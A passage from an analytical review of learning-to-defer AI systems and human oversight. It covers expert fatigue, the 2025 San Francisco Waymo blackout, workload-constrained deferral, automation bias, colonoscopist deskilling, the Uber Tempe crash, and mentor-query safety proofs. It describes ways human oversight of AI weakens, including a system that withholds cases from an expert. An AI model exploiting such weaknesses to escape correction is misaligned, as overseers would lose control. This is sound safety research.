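Like Dang and colleagues, Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. Their algorithm usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks at random among all the labels and experts. With ten classes, one expert and a 5% chance of a random pick, it consults the expert at random in about 0.45% of cases and gives a random label in about 4.5%. It needs the random labels because it also learns to classify from feedback on its own answers. A designer who already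 has a trained model could leave them out and explore only by deferring.

Such checks add few errors but are slow. If a site reads 100 dense-tissue scans a day and the system sends the radiologist one in 20, she reads five. If her accuracy really is 70%, this adds half an error a day. Telling 70% from 88% with fair confidence takes about 30 verified answers, or six days, but a tired radiologist recovers overnight. Occasional checks can therefore catch a lasting change, such as a return from illness, but not changes within a single shift.

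### Counting workload and borrowing evidence

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases it has sent to the expert instead of relying on feedback about whether she was correct. It models her accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then declining as her workload grows. The system may therefore pass up a small gain from deferring a case now to keep her fresh for a harder case later. It learns this trade-off by reinforcement learning, within limits on how much work she gets.

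Each system's score is its accuracy averaged over every split of the work between model and expert. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, the proposed system scored 71.7 and its best rival 67.5 when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. None of the systems had trained on that pattern. When the expert stayed above 80%, the lead was smaller, at 79.7 to 77.3, and dividing the work between the model and the expert was no better than leaving all of it to one of the two.

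Counting cases avoids the blind spot about correctness, but workload never falls within a session, so the system treats an expert who has rested for an hour as no fresher than before. It also can't detect that an expert is having a bad day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated their experts and that the model treats every case as equally tiring, although a deferring system sends people the hard ones. In one test they used a published curve from radiologists whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, but the simulated expert was classifying colon tissue. In the English screening data, false alarms became less frequent as readers worked through their cases, so a fatigue curve from one workplace could make the system withhold cases from experts who are improving.

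*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles experts whose accuracy changes, and does so without random exploration. The experts are forecasting programs, and the system either issues its own forecast or pays to use one of theirs. It learns from an archive how the experts' forecasts move together with each other and with the outcome. Because it sees the outcome in every round, it can update its estimates of experts it did not consult. On weather data from Jena, its cost was 9.6% lower than that of the best of eight competing methods. On data from Delhi, it had the lowest cost although it consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds.

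The proof that exploration is unnecessary requires accurate candidate models, and either an archive that rules out the inaccurate ones or live outcomes that reveal how the experts compare. Live outcomes could plausibly do this for forecasting programs, since a sudden change in demand or weather affects many of them at once and shows up in the outcome. But if a patient turns out to have cancer, that doesn't show whether a radiologist who never saw the scan was tired. The system has to estimate her accuracy from her own answers, so it can't detect a change while it isn't consulting her.

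### Keeping cases from a weak expert

A system that rates the expert as poor keeps more cases for itself. This is the right response if the model's confidence is accurate, as the theory assumes. But the network receives feedback only about the expert. Suppose a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy on dense tissue from 80% to 60% without lowering its stated confidence, and that same afternoon the radiologist's accuracy is down to 76%. The system compares 76% with 80% and keeps the scans, so the team makes 40 errors per 100 instead of 24. Vara's site monitoring checks the software separately, but the drift-aware rule has no such check.

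Mou and colleagues warn that this shift can reduce human oversight when the model is wrong, and say that experts should still be able to override it. They also want strict limits on the use of each expert's record, because an employer could use it to monitor staff. But an override protects patients only if the radiologist looks at the case, and the scans at risk here are the ones the system has stopped showing her.

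## Robotaxis waiting for remote help, and experts who are not available

Tracking an expert's accuracy helps only when the expert is available. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

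The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it asks remote staff to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that answers usually come promptly. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

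According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to move the car in the rest. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and Waymo did not disclose how long the stops lasted.

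Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Fortune (2025) reported two days after the outage that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

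Officials have pressed the company ever since. At a conference before the commission in January 2026, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). After gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked the state for rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the state ordered the cars off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The order followed trouble in construction zones, not the blackout, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

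### Why the requests arrive together

Remote help is affordable because cars rarely need it at the same moment. If a company runs 1,000 cars, and each sends one request an hour that takes someone 30 seconds to answer, the requests keep about eight people busy. With 20 people on duty, fewer than one request in 1,000 has to wait, as long as the cars need help independently.

A blackout removes that independence. Every car runs the same software and meets the same unfamiliar scene, so the cars become uncertain together. If each car sends twelve requests an hour, the company needs 100 people to answer them. The table shows what happens if it still has 20.

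| Requests per car per hour | People needed | Cars waiting at any moment, with 20 people | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3 | 25 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 50 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 100 | 800 | 20 minutes |

Twenty people answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 25 minutes at best. A car that would ask for help twelve times an hour if it never had to wait instead drives for four and a half minutes, waits for 20 and spends half a minute getting its answer. The operators can keep up with 2.4 requests per car per hour. Above that rate, waits grow quickly, which fits an evening that went well for hours before it went wrong.

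A larger fleet doesn't solve this, because a blackout multiplies the work by twelve whether a company has 1,000 cars or 10,000. When requests are independent, a larger company does need proportionally fewer spare people, since the number of busy staff typically fluctuates by about a third for 1,000 cars and by only about a ninth for 10,000. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also observed that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

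Questions that arrive together often have the same answer, so with Waymo's regional marking one person can settle in a minute what would otherwise take thousands of separate checks. But a mistake then affects every crossing the decision covers. If staff wrongly approve one crossing in 1,000, checking 7,000 crossings separately produces about seven mistakes. A single decision for all 7,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong everywhere. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a city can cope with seven bad crossings more easily than 7,000.

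### Learning while experts come and go

In the setting of Dang and colleagues, where the set of experts on duty can change from one case to the next, each round has three steps:

1. The system sees the input and a list of the experts on duty.
2. It either answers or picks an expert from the list.
3. It finds out only whether the chosen answer was right and, if it deferred, what the consultation cost.

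The system scores each possible answer and each expert with a weighted sum of the input's features. The training loss ignores the scores of absent experts, so being off duty doesn't lower an expert's score.

Dang and colleagues prove that the system's total regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. Leaving out constants, this bounds the average regret per case at 0.1 after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after a million. The proof assumes, among other things, that one fixed set of weights would do as well on the training loss as the best weights chosen separately for each case.

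They also prove a faster rate, the square root of T, under the condition that one option holds nearly all of a combined total. This total is the sum of the probabilities of the possible answers, which add up to 1, and the expected value of each expert on duty, which is at most 1. An expert can never hold more than half of it, so the condition requires one answer to be almost certain and every available expert to be almost worthless. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical case and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

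Absences can do harm even when regret is low, because regret compares the system with the best fixed rule of the same kind, which has the same experts available in each round. If nobody is on duty for a month, both the system and its benchmark answer alone, and the regret can be low however bad the answers are. The proof also assumes that the pattern of availability is fixed before the run begins, so it doesn't cover what happened in San Francisco, where the cars' own requests left too few people free to answer them.

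In most of the experiments, experts came and went at random, each initially available 70% of the time. On 100,000 news articles in four categories, the system learned to send articles to experts who knew the category, even as the experts' knowledge drifted. The test with human labels used noisy photographs in ten categories. For this test, the researchers built three experts from groups of annotators and made each expert unreliable outside four categories. All three were always available.

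| | Learned system | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Share of cases sent to experts | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the three experts on cases they received | 73%, 80%, 58% | 42%, 35%, 43% |

Under the confidence rule, the model answered whenever it was at least 50% confident and otherwise passed the case to a random expert. The learned system chose its experts much better, but it answered only 5% of the cases itself. Its overall accuracy implies that it got only about one in seven of those right, perhaps because many were random answers given for exploration. By the same arithmetic, about 88% of the model's own answers under the confidence rule were right. So although the learned system scored better with the three experts available, it might have done worse without them.

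### Limits on each person's workload

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a model can learn little about the cases the expert will take when it is trained together with its deferral rule, a common approach used in Mozannar and Sontag's method. If the expert is absent, the model has to answer those cases itself. They instead train the model on every case and separately estimate how likely each expert is to be right.

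Their system also respects a limit on how many cases each person can take, which the operator sets for each batch when the system is in use. Sending each case to whoever is best at it can waste a scarce expert. Suppose she has time for one more case:

| Case | Expert's chance of being right | Model's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If case A arrives first, a rule that handles one case at a time gives it to the expert and leaves B to the model. On average they get 1.55 of the two right. Giving B to the expert and A to the model raises this to 1.80. Alves and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches through possible assignments, to find the best split for a whole batch. This suits a bank that reviews its alerts once a day, but a car at a junction can't wait for the rest of the batch.

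They tested the system on simulated applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. As in cancer screening, accuracy is a poor goal when nearly all cases are harmless, so Alves and colleagues gave a missed fraud a cost of 1 and a wrongly rejected customer a cost of 0.057, and weighted the training examples accordingly. Nine simulated analysts and one model shared the alerts, each taking about a tenth. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts in three of the six scenarios:

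| Cost of a wrong rejection | Model alone | Random assignment | Best available expert, case by case | Whole batch at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

Assigning the whole batch of cases together worked better than assigning them one at a time in five of the six scenarios. In the other, the difference was too small to be conclusive, and random assignment did about as well. Without any analysts, costs would be 22% to 45% higher across the six scenarios, even with a model trained on every case. The simulated analysts never tired and had no queue, so the test can't show how overload would affect them.

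### Experts the system has not met

When the usual expert is away, someone else may be free who isn't in the system's training data. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a deferral rule that doesn't depend on who the expert is. The rule uses a small sample of a person's past answers to estimate her accuracy on each class and the uncertainty of that estimate, then compares these figures with the model's confidence.

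The method initially treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. A substitute radiologist who recognized 8 of 10 melanomas gets an estimate of 9/12, or 75%, give or take 12 points. If she had recognized 80 of 100, the estimate would be 79%, give or take 4. Someone with no record starts at 50%, unless the designers enter prior knowledge, such as a specialty in skin cancer. On four collections of medical images, the method improved on earlier ones by up to 28% when the experts differed from those in training.

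*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) proposes a way to defer to people without training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the model answers. If it contains "cat" and "dog", the system picks the person who has been best at telling cats from dogs, even if she is poor at recognizing ships. Operators can add or remove people at any time, provided they have a record of each person's past answers.

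On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labelled by online workers, the best version of the system reached 99.57% accuracy. The model alone reached 92.39%, and always using the label from the most accurate worker who had labelled the photograph gave 98.95%. Bary and colleagues report the result for the setting that turned out best, so a system in use would probably do slightly worse. The lead over the best worker disappeared when the system had only about 150 past answers from each worker.

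Both methods make it easier to replace an absent expert, but neither removes the need for one. To get the 99.57% result, the system consulted a person on about 63% of the photographs. The methods make up for missing information about experts, so they could not have helped much in San Francisco, where there were too few people.

### What to do when nobody answers

A system that has sent a request and received no reply has four basic options:

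- It can wait. This is harmless if the answer is on its way and the world holds still in the meantime.
- It can stop, for example by pulling over or cancelling the task. This works if there is a safe place or state to stop in.
- It can act on its own best guess. The risk is greatest in unfamiliar situations, which are the reason for asking.
- It can ask someone else. This works if the other person is free when the usual one is not.

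Whether a robotaxi should wait for remote help depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose a collision is as bad as blocking a junction for 100,000 minutes, and crossing without a check carries a one-in-10,000 risk of a collision. On average, crossing is then as bad as blocking the junction for ten minutes. The car should wait if an answer is expected within 30 seconds, but cross at once if the queue is known to be 20 minutes long. Waiting ten minutes and then crossing would be twice as bad, on average, as crossing immediately.

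If an ambulance is behind the car and makes each minute of blocking 50 times as bad, crossing is better than any wait longer than 12 seconds. But a car that is unsure whether it can cross safely probably doesn't know its collision risk to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size would change the 12-second limit by the same factor. Designers therefore have to choose the default in advance for each kind of place where the car might get stuck.

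The blackout showed that stopping can be dangerous. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At the substation where the outage began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. The agency cautions that it cannot always separate the cars' effects from the outage's, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

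Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars were still on the streets because they had to get to a parking place or a depot. A car that has stopped in a junction has to finish crossing before it can park, so pulling over may require the same manoeuvre its software was uncertain about.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that night, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo explained at a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had delayed the hotline too. A shared cause like this makes a second helper less useful as a backup. If two helpers are each unavailable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable only 0.25% of the time, but if the same events keep both of them busy, the figure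 stays at 5%.

In practice the second helper was often a firefighter or a police officer. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. The plans need to grow because one stopped car blocks a lane, but several cars following the same default can close a street.

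### An unanswered query in the proofs

The safety proofs assume that the mentor always responds at once. Designers can choose a default action for when nobody responds, but they then have to check whether the theorems still hold.

Cohen and Hutter's theorems hold for a mentor whose behaviour depends on chance and on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant is sometimes away, and the valves then stay as they are. "The operator if she answers, otherwise no change" is itself a policy, so the theorems apply to it if it is on the agent's list of possible mentors. But the exception for the mentor's own mistakes then covers the default too. If leaving the valves alone bursts a pipe, that does not violate the theorem, and the agent may then lose its protection against bursting one itself. The agent's guaranteed reward also falls to what the operator and the default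 achieve together.

Kosoy's proof is harder to extend because the default, like the mentor, would have to avoid traps in every state, and stopping a car does not always avoid them. The agent would also learn from the default, so if the car stands still whenever nobody answers, the agent would learn that standing still is safe in that state.

Plaut and colleagues require the mentor to be fixed. A mentor who works shifts could still meet this requirement if the input included the time of day. An overloaded help desk could not, because whether one car gets an answer depends on how many others are asking, which the car's input does not include.

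The safety trigger in Ebtekar and Cohen's agent fires when the agent's own best plan looks disastrous, so carrying on with that plan is a poor default if the mentor doesn't respond. A trusted program could serve as a mentor that is always available, but like a human mentor, it would have to start from whatever state the agent had left.

These proofs also assume that each agent has its own mentors. They show that queries become rare over time but do not limit how many agents ask at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each send one 30-second query a day to the same person. She can answer them all in a little over eight hours of work if they arrive evenly, but if a blackout prompts all of them in the same minute, the last copy waits more than eight hours.

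## Experts who change because the AI defers to them

In the San Francisco blackout, the cars' requests took up all the time of the people who could answer them. Deferring to a person can also change how well she decides, even when she has plenty of time. Designers usually estimate an expert's chance of being right from answers she gave while working alone. That estimate is wrong if she decides differently when she knows a machine passed her the case, or if she loses skill because the machine does most of the work.

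### What the system tells the expert

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the message that comes with a deferred case affects the person's answer. They used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project with motion-triggered cameras. Heat and wind also trigger the cameras, so about 70% of the pictures show no animal. A model judged whether each picture contained an animal, and deferred on the 1% where its score fell in an uncertain middle range. On past data, the model was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers 96.1%.

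The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 pictures on which the model had deferred, chosen so that its best guess was right on exactly half. The message with each picture included the model's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both or neither. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on every picture.

| Participants' accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
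|---|---|---|
| Message mentions the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Message does not mention it | 58.4% | about 56% |

Bondi and colleagues report the two figures on the left, and the two on the right follow from averages they give. They suspect people concentrated harder on pictures they thought were difficult, but they did not record how long anyone spent.

The prediction lowered accuracy because people relied on the model most when they were unsure, and they did worse on the pictures that the model also got wrong. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures that the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy once the model was right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred.

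Even with the best message, people were far less accurate than the volunteers had been on the whole collection, partly because a system that defers well sends them the hard pictures. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other data or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test. The deferral notice helped both, but the other effects differed slightly.

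A later experiment with clinicians was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide, on paper, how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them, so each case requires three decisions. Everyone first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a filter replaced the predictions it marked as harmful with a notice that the model "defers to you". It removed every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

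| On the decisions where the filter would step in | No AI | Predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the clinicians from overtreating, but they still missed 11 more needed treatments in every 100 than they had without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them still took a deferral to mean the patient didn't have it, or that the causes the AI mentioned came to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, although the rate of unneeded treatments hardly changed.

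Clinicians who had never used such a tool missed 13 more treatments per 100, while those who had used one missed only 2 more. This might be because people learn what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare the two groups.

The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was too small to rule out chance. If it is real, it can reverse the decision to defer. A model that is right on 58% of such decisions should defer to a clinician who is right on 62%, but not to one who is right on 55%. Most developers test deferral rules on old records, so they would miss the drop. To detect it, they would have to collect experts' answers while showing them the same notice that the finished system will use.

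### Colonoscopists after the AI arrived

Months of working with an AI may change a person's skill, whereas the wording of a message affects a single decision. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on her screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. During a trial at these centres, the software was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still worked without it part of the time.

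In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Only four of the 19 doctors improved. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it.

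The study has other possible explanations for the fall, several of which its authors raise:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They did 74% more examinations in the second period, and hurried doctors may look less carefully.
- The two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whatever happens in between.
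- With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that gap could be chance. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would lower both figures, whereas lost skill should matter less while the software is helping.

The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

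Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Their odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. The seven less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they were no better or worse afterwards than before. That result is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

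The two studies are hard to compare because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which an inattentive doctor might miss first. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI by the time researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies.

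A loss of skill that fades after the AI is gone is still a problem for a deferring system, because the expert gets her cases while the AI is running. Her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. But neither study tested deferral. The software only marked spots on a screen, and a doctor still examined every patient. A system that took over the easy patients would leave her with fewer examinations, and we can't tell from these studies how much skill she would lose as a result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or a weak design that still needs a proper test.

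### A backup driver with little to do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software and the employee.

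Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times herself with the system in control. While the car was moving that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the place where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
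|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object, which it takes for a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and fails to predict the woman's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, but holds back braking for a second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
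| 0.02 | Hands over the steering | Turns the wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms and to let the driver take over if the danger was real. In effect, the design deferred to her in the last second, when she had no time left to act. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

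The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine too little because it rarely fails. Uber contributed by doing little to counter this. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of employees per car from two to one, which removed a second observer whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Its cars had driver-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018.

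One crash can't show how much of the distraction came from the automation. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, and the report has no comparison group. NTSB's explanation relies on earlier research in fields such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring, where people were worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom failed.

Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the driver that it was about to switch itself off, and she took control within three seconds. She responded to a clear request but failed to keep watching without one. Plaut and colleagues' learner and the pessimistic agent ask for help themselves, so their mentors need not watch all the time. That advantage depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and took another 4.4 seconds to recognize an emergency.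 An agent whose test for unfamiliar situations fails in the same way would not ask its mentor for help.

Designs built around an off switch require more of the overseer. Under the vigilance condition that Nayebi borrows from Carey and Everitt, the overseer must order a shutdown whenever she has good reason to, without being prompted, as the Tempe driver was supposed to do.

### Why rare queries can weaken a mentor

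Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained the underlying problem in industrial plants. A designer who distrusts the operator automates as much as possible and leaves her the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who only watches loses her skill at the controls, so a formerly experienced person may be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. These losses matter because an emergency requires more skill than usual.

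She also doesn't know what has been happening recently. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over has very little information to act on until she has had time to check. Watching more closely doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

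Bainbridge thought the operators of her day still relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Strauch later reused the title of her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, and added his verdict as a subtitle, "Still Unresolved After All These Years".

Her argument points to a problem with the central promise of the safety designs. Cohen and Hutter prove that queries to the mentor become rare, and Plaut and colleagues prove that they take up a shrinking share of rounds. Both present this as a success, but a mentor who seldom acts gets less practice. If the agent asks only about unfamiliar situations, the mentor also sees only strange cases and has not followed the events that led to them.

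Applying these findings to people who oversee advanced AI agents is an inference. The studies above covered online volunteers, clinicians and a driver, and Bainbridge wrote about plant operators. Skill and attention probably fade for similar reasons whatever the machine is, but the six-percentage-point figure from Poland should not be used as an estimate for a mentor.

If the inference holds, the regret bound in Plaut and colleagues' theorem no longer has a clear meaning. The bound compares the agent with a mentor who acts in every round and would therefore stay in practice. The proof treats this mentor as the same person who answers the agent's queries, but that person would fall out of practice. If the designers measured the mentor's skill before they switched the agent on, they measured it while the mentor was still in practice.

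The argument is weaker in some designs than in others. In Plaut and colleagues' work, queries make up a shrinking share of rounds, but their total number keeps growing. Ignoring constants, the agent in their 2025 algorithm with one-dimensional inputs asks in about 1% of rounds over a run of 100 million. An agent that makes one decision a second would finish that run in a little over three years and send its mentor 864 queries a day. The danger would be that she starts to approve answers out of habit. An agent that makes one decision an hour, with the same 1% share, would ask her about once every four days.

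Their 2024 algorithm also sends the mentor many ordinary cases. In the example with a million rounds, about 100,000 of the 110,000 queries were random checks drawn from ordinary work. Designers who removed those checks to save the mentor time would also remove most of her practice.

A mentor who loses skill because the agent asks her less often may still do less harm in total. Suppose a practised mentor answers 2% of queries wrongly and the agent asks in 10% of rounds, so she gives two wrong answers per 1,000 rounds. If the agent then asks in 1% of rounds and her error rate triples to 6%, she gives 0.6 wrong answers per 1,000 rounds. Lost skill raises the total only if her error rate grows by a larger factor than the queries fall. However, the remaining queries are likely to be the hardest, and a single mistake of the wrong kind can remove the pessimistic agent's protection against a catastrophe.

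In learning to defer, a system that underestimates an expert's accuracy can make its estimate come true by taking away the expert's practice. Suppose a system underrates a radiologist after a bad morning and stops consulting her on dense-tissue scans. She was 88% accurate on them and the model is 80% accurate, but after a year without practice her accuracy falls to 78%. Any later check will then confirm that the model should keep these scans, even though the team makes 20 errors per 100 scans instead of the 12 it would have made had she stayed in practice.

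### Keeping the mentor in practice

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, which restores both their skill and their knowledge of the plant's recent state. The Golden Handcuffs agent already does something similar by handing over control at random times. After a billion steps, the intervals between handovers average about 1,000 steps, and each handover lasts about 35 steps if the discount factor is 0.9 and about 345 if it is 0.99. At one action a second, even the longer handover lasts under six minutes, while Bainbridge's operators took a quarter of an hour just to understand what was going on.

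Handovers announced in advance and long enough to be useful would fit her advice better, but they also give the mentor more chances to slip. If an operator takes over for half an hour per shift at one action a second, and accidentally opens the toxic vent once in 100,000 actions, she will open it about once every 56 shifts, and the first such slip ends Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for the vent. Practice on the real plant therefore reduces the protection that a skilled mentor is meant to preserve.

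Drills on a simulator avoid this, as long as the agent does not treat them as part of its history. Bainbridge says a simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need one that closely imitates the real plant to learn fast and accurate reactions. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and the pessimistic agent is attractive mainly because it guards against catastrophes its designers can't describe. For such faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and having operators practise solving problems with the information available. That would help a mentor in an unfamiliar situation, though it can't teach her which button is safe.

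The third possibility is a mentor who keeps doing the same work independently. The Polish study partly tests this, because doctors did 47% of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, an average of 34 each over the three months. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. But the fall may have come from busier clinics, in which case the study gives no reason to doubt this remedy. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

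Independent work is also useful in learning to defer. If the expert also reads a random sample of the cases that the system keeps, without seeing the model's answer, she practises on ordinary cases and the system gets the feedback that Mou and colleagues hoped to gain from occasional extra deferrals. This takes some of the time that the system was supposed to save her. None of these studies measured how many cases a week would be enough.

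None of these remedies helps if the mentor has only seconds. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail that fast needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable. Uber's car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had turned it off while its own system was driving because the two could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

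Bainbridge expected that, where people have time to act, the most successful automated systems would need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. A designer who budgets for the mentor according to how many queries the AI makes would cut that spending when it is most needed.

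## Coding agents that ask permission

A mentor whom the agent rarely asks may lose her skill. Coding agents have the opposite problem, because they can ask their users dozens or hundreds of questions a day. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Before taking an action that could do damage, it traditionally shows the user the command and waits for her to approve or refuse it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so this is probably the most common way people now oversee an AI that defers to them.

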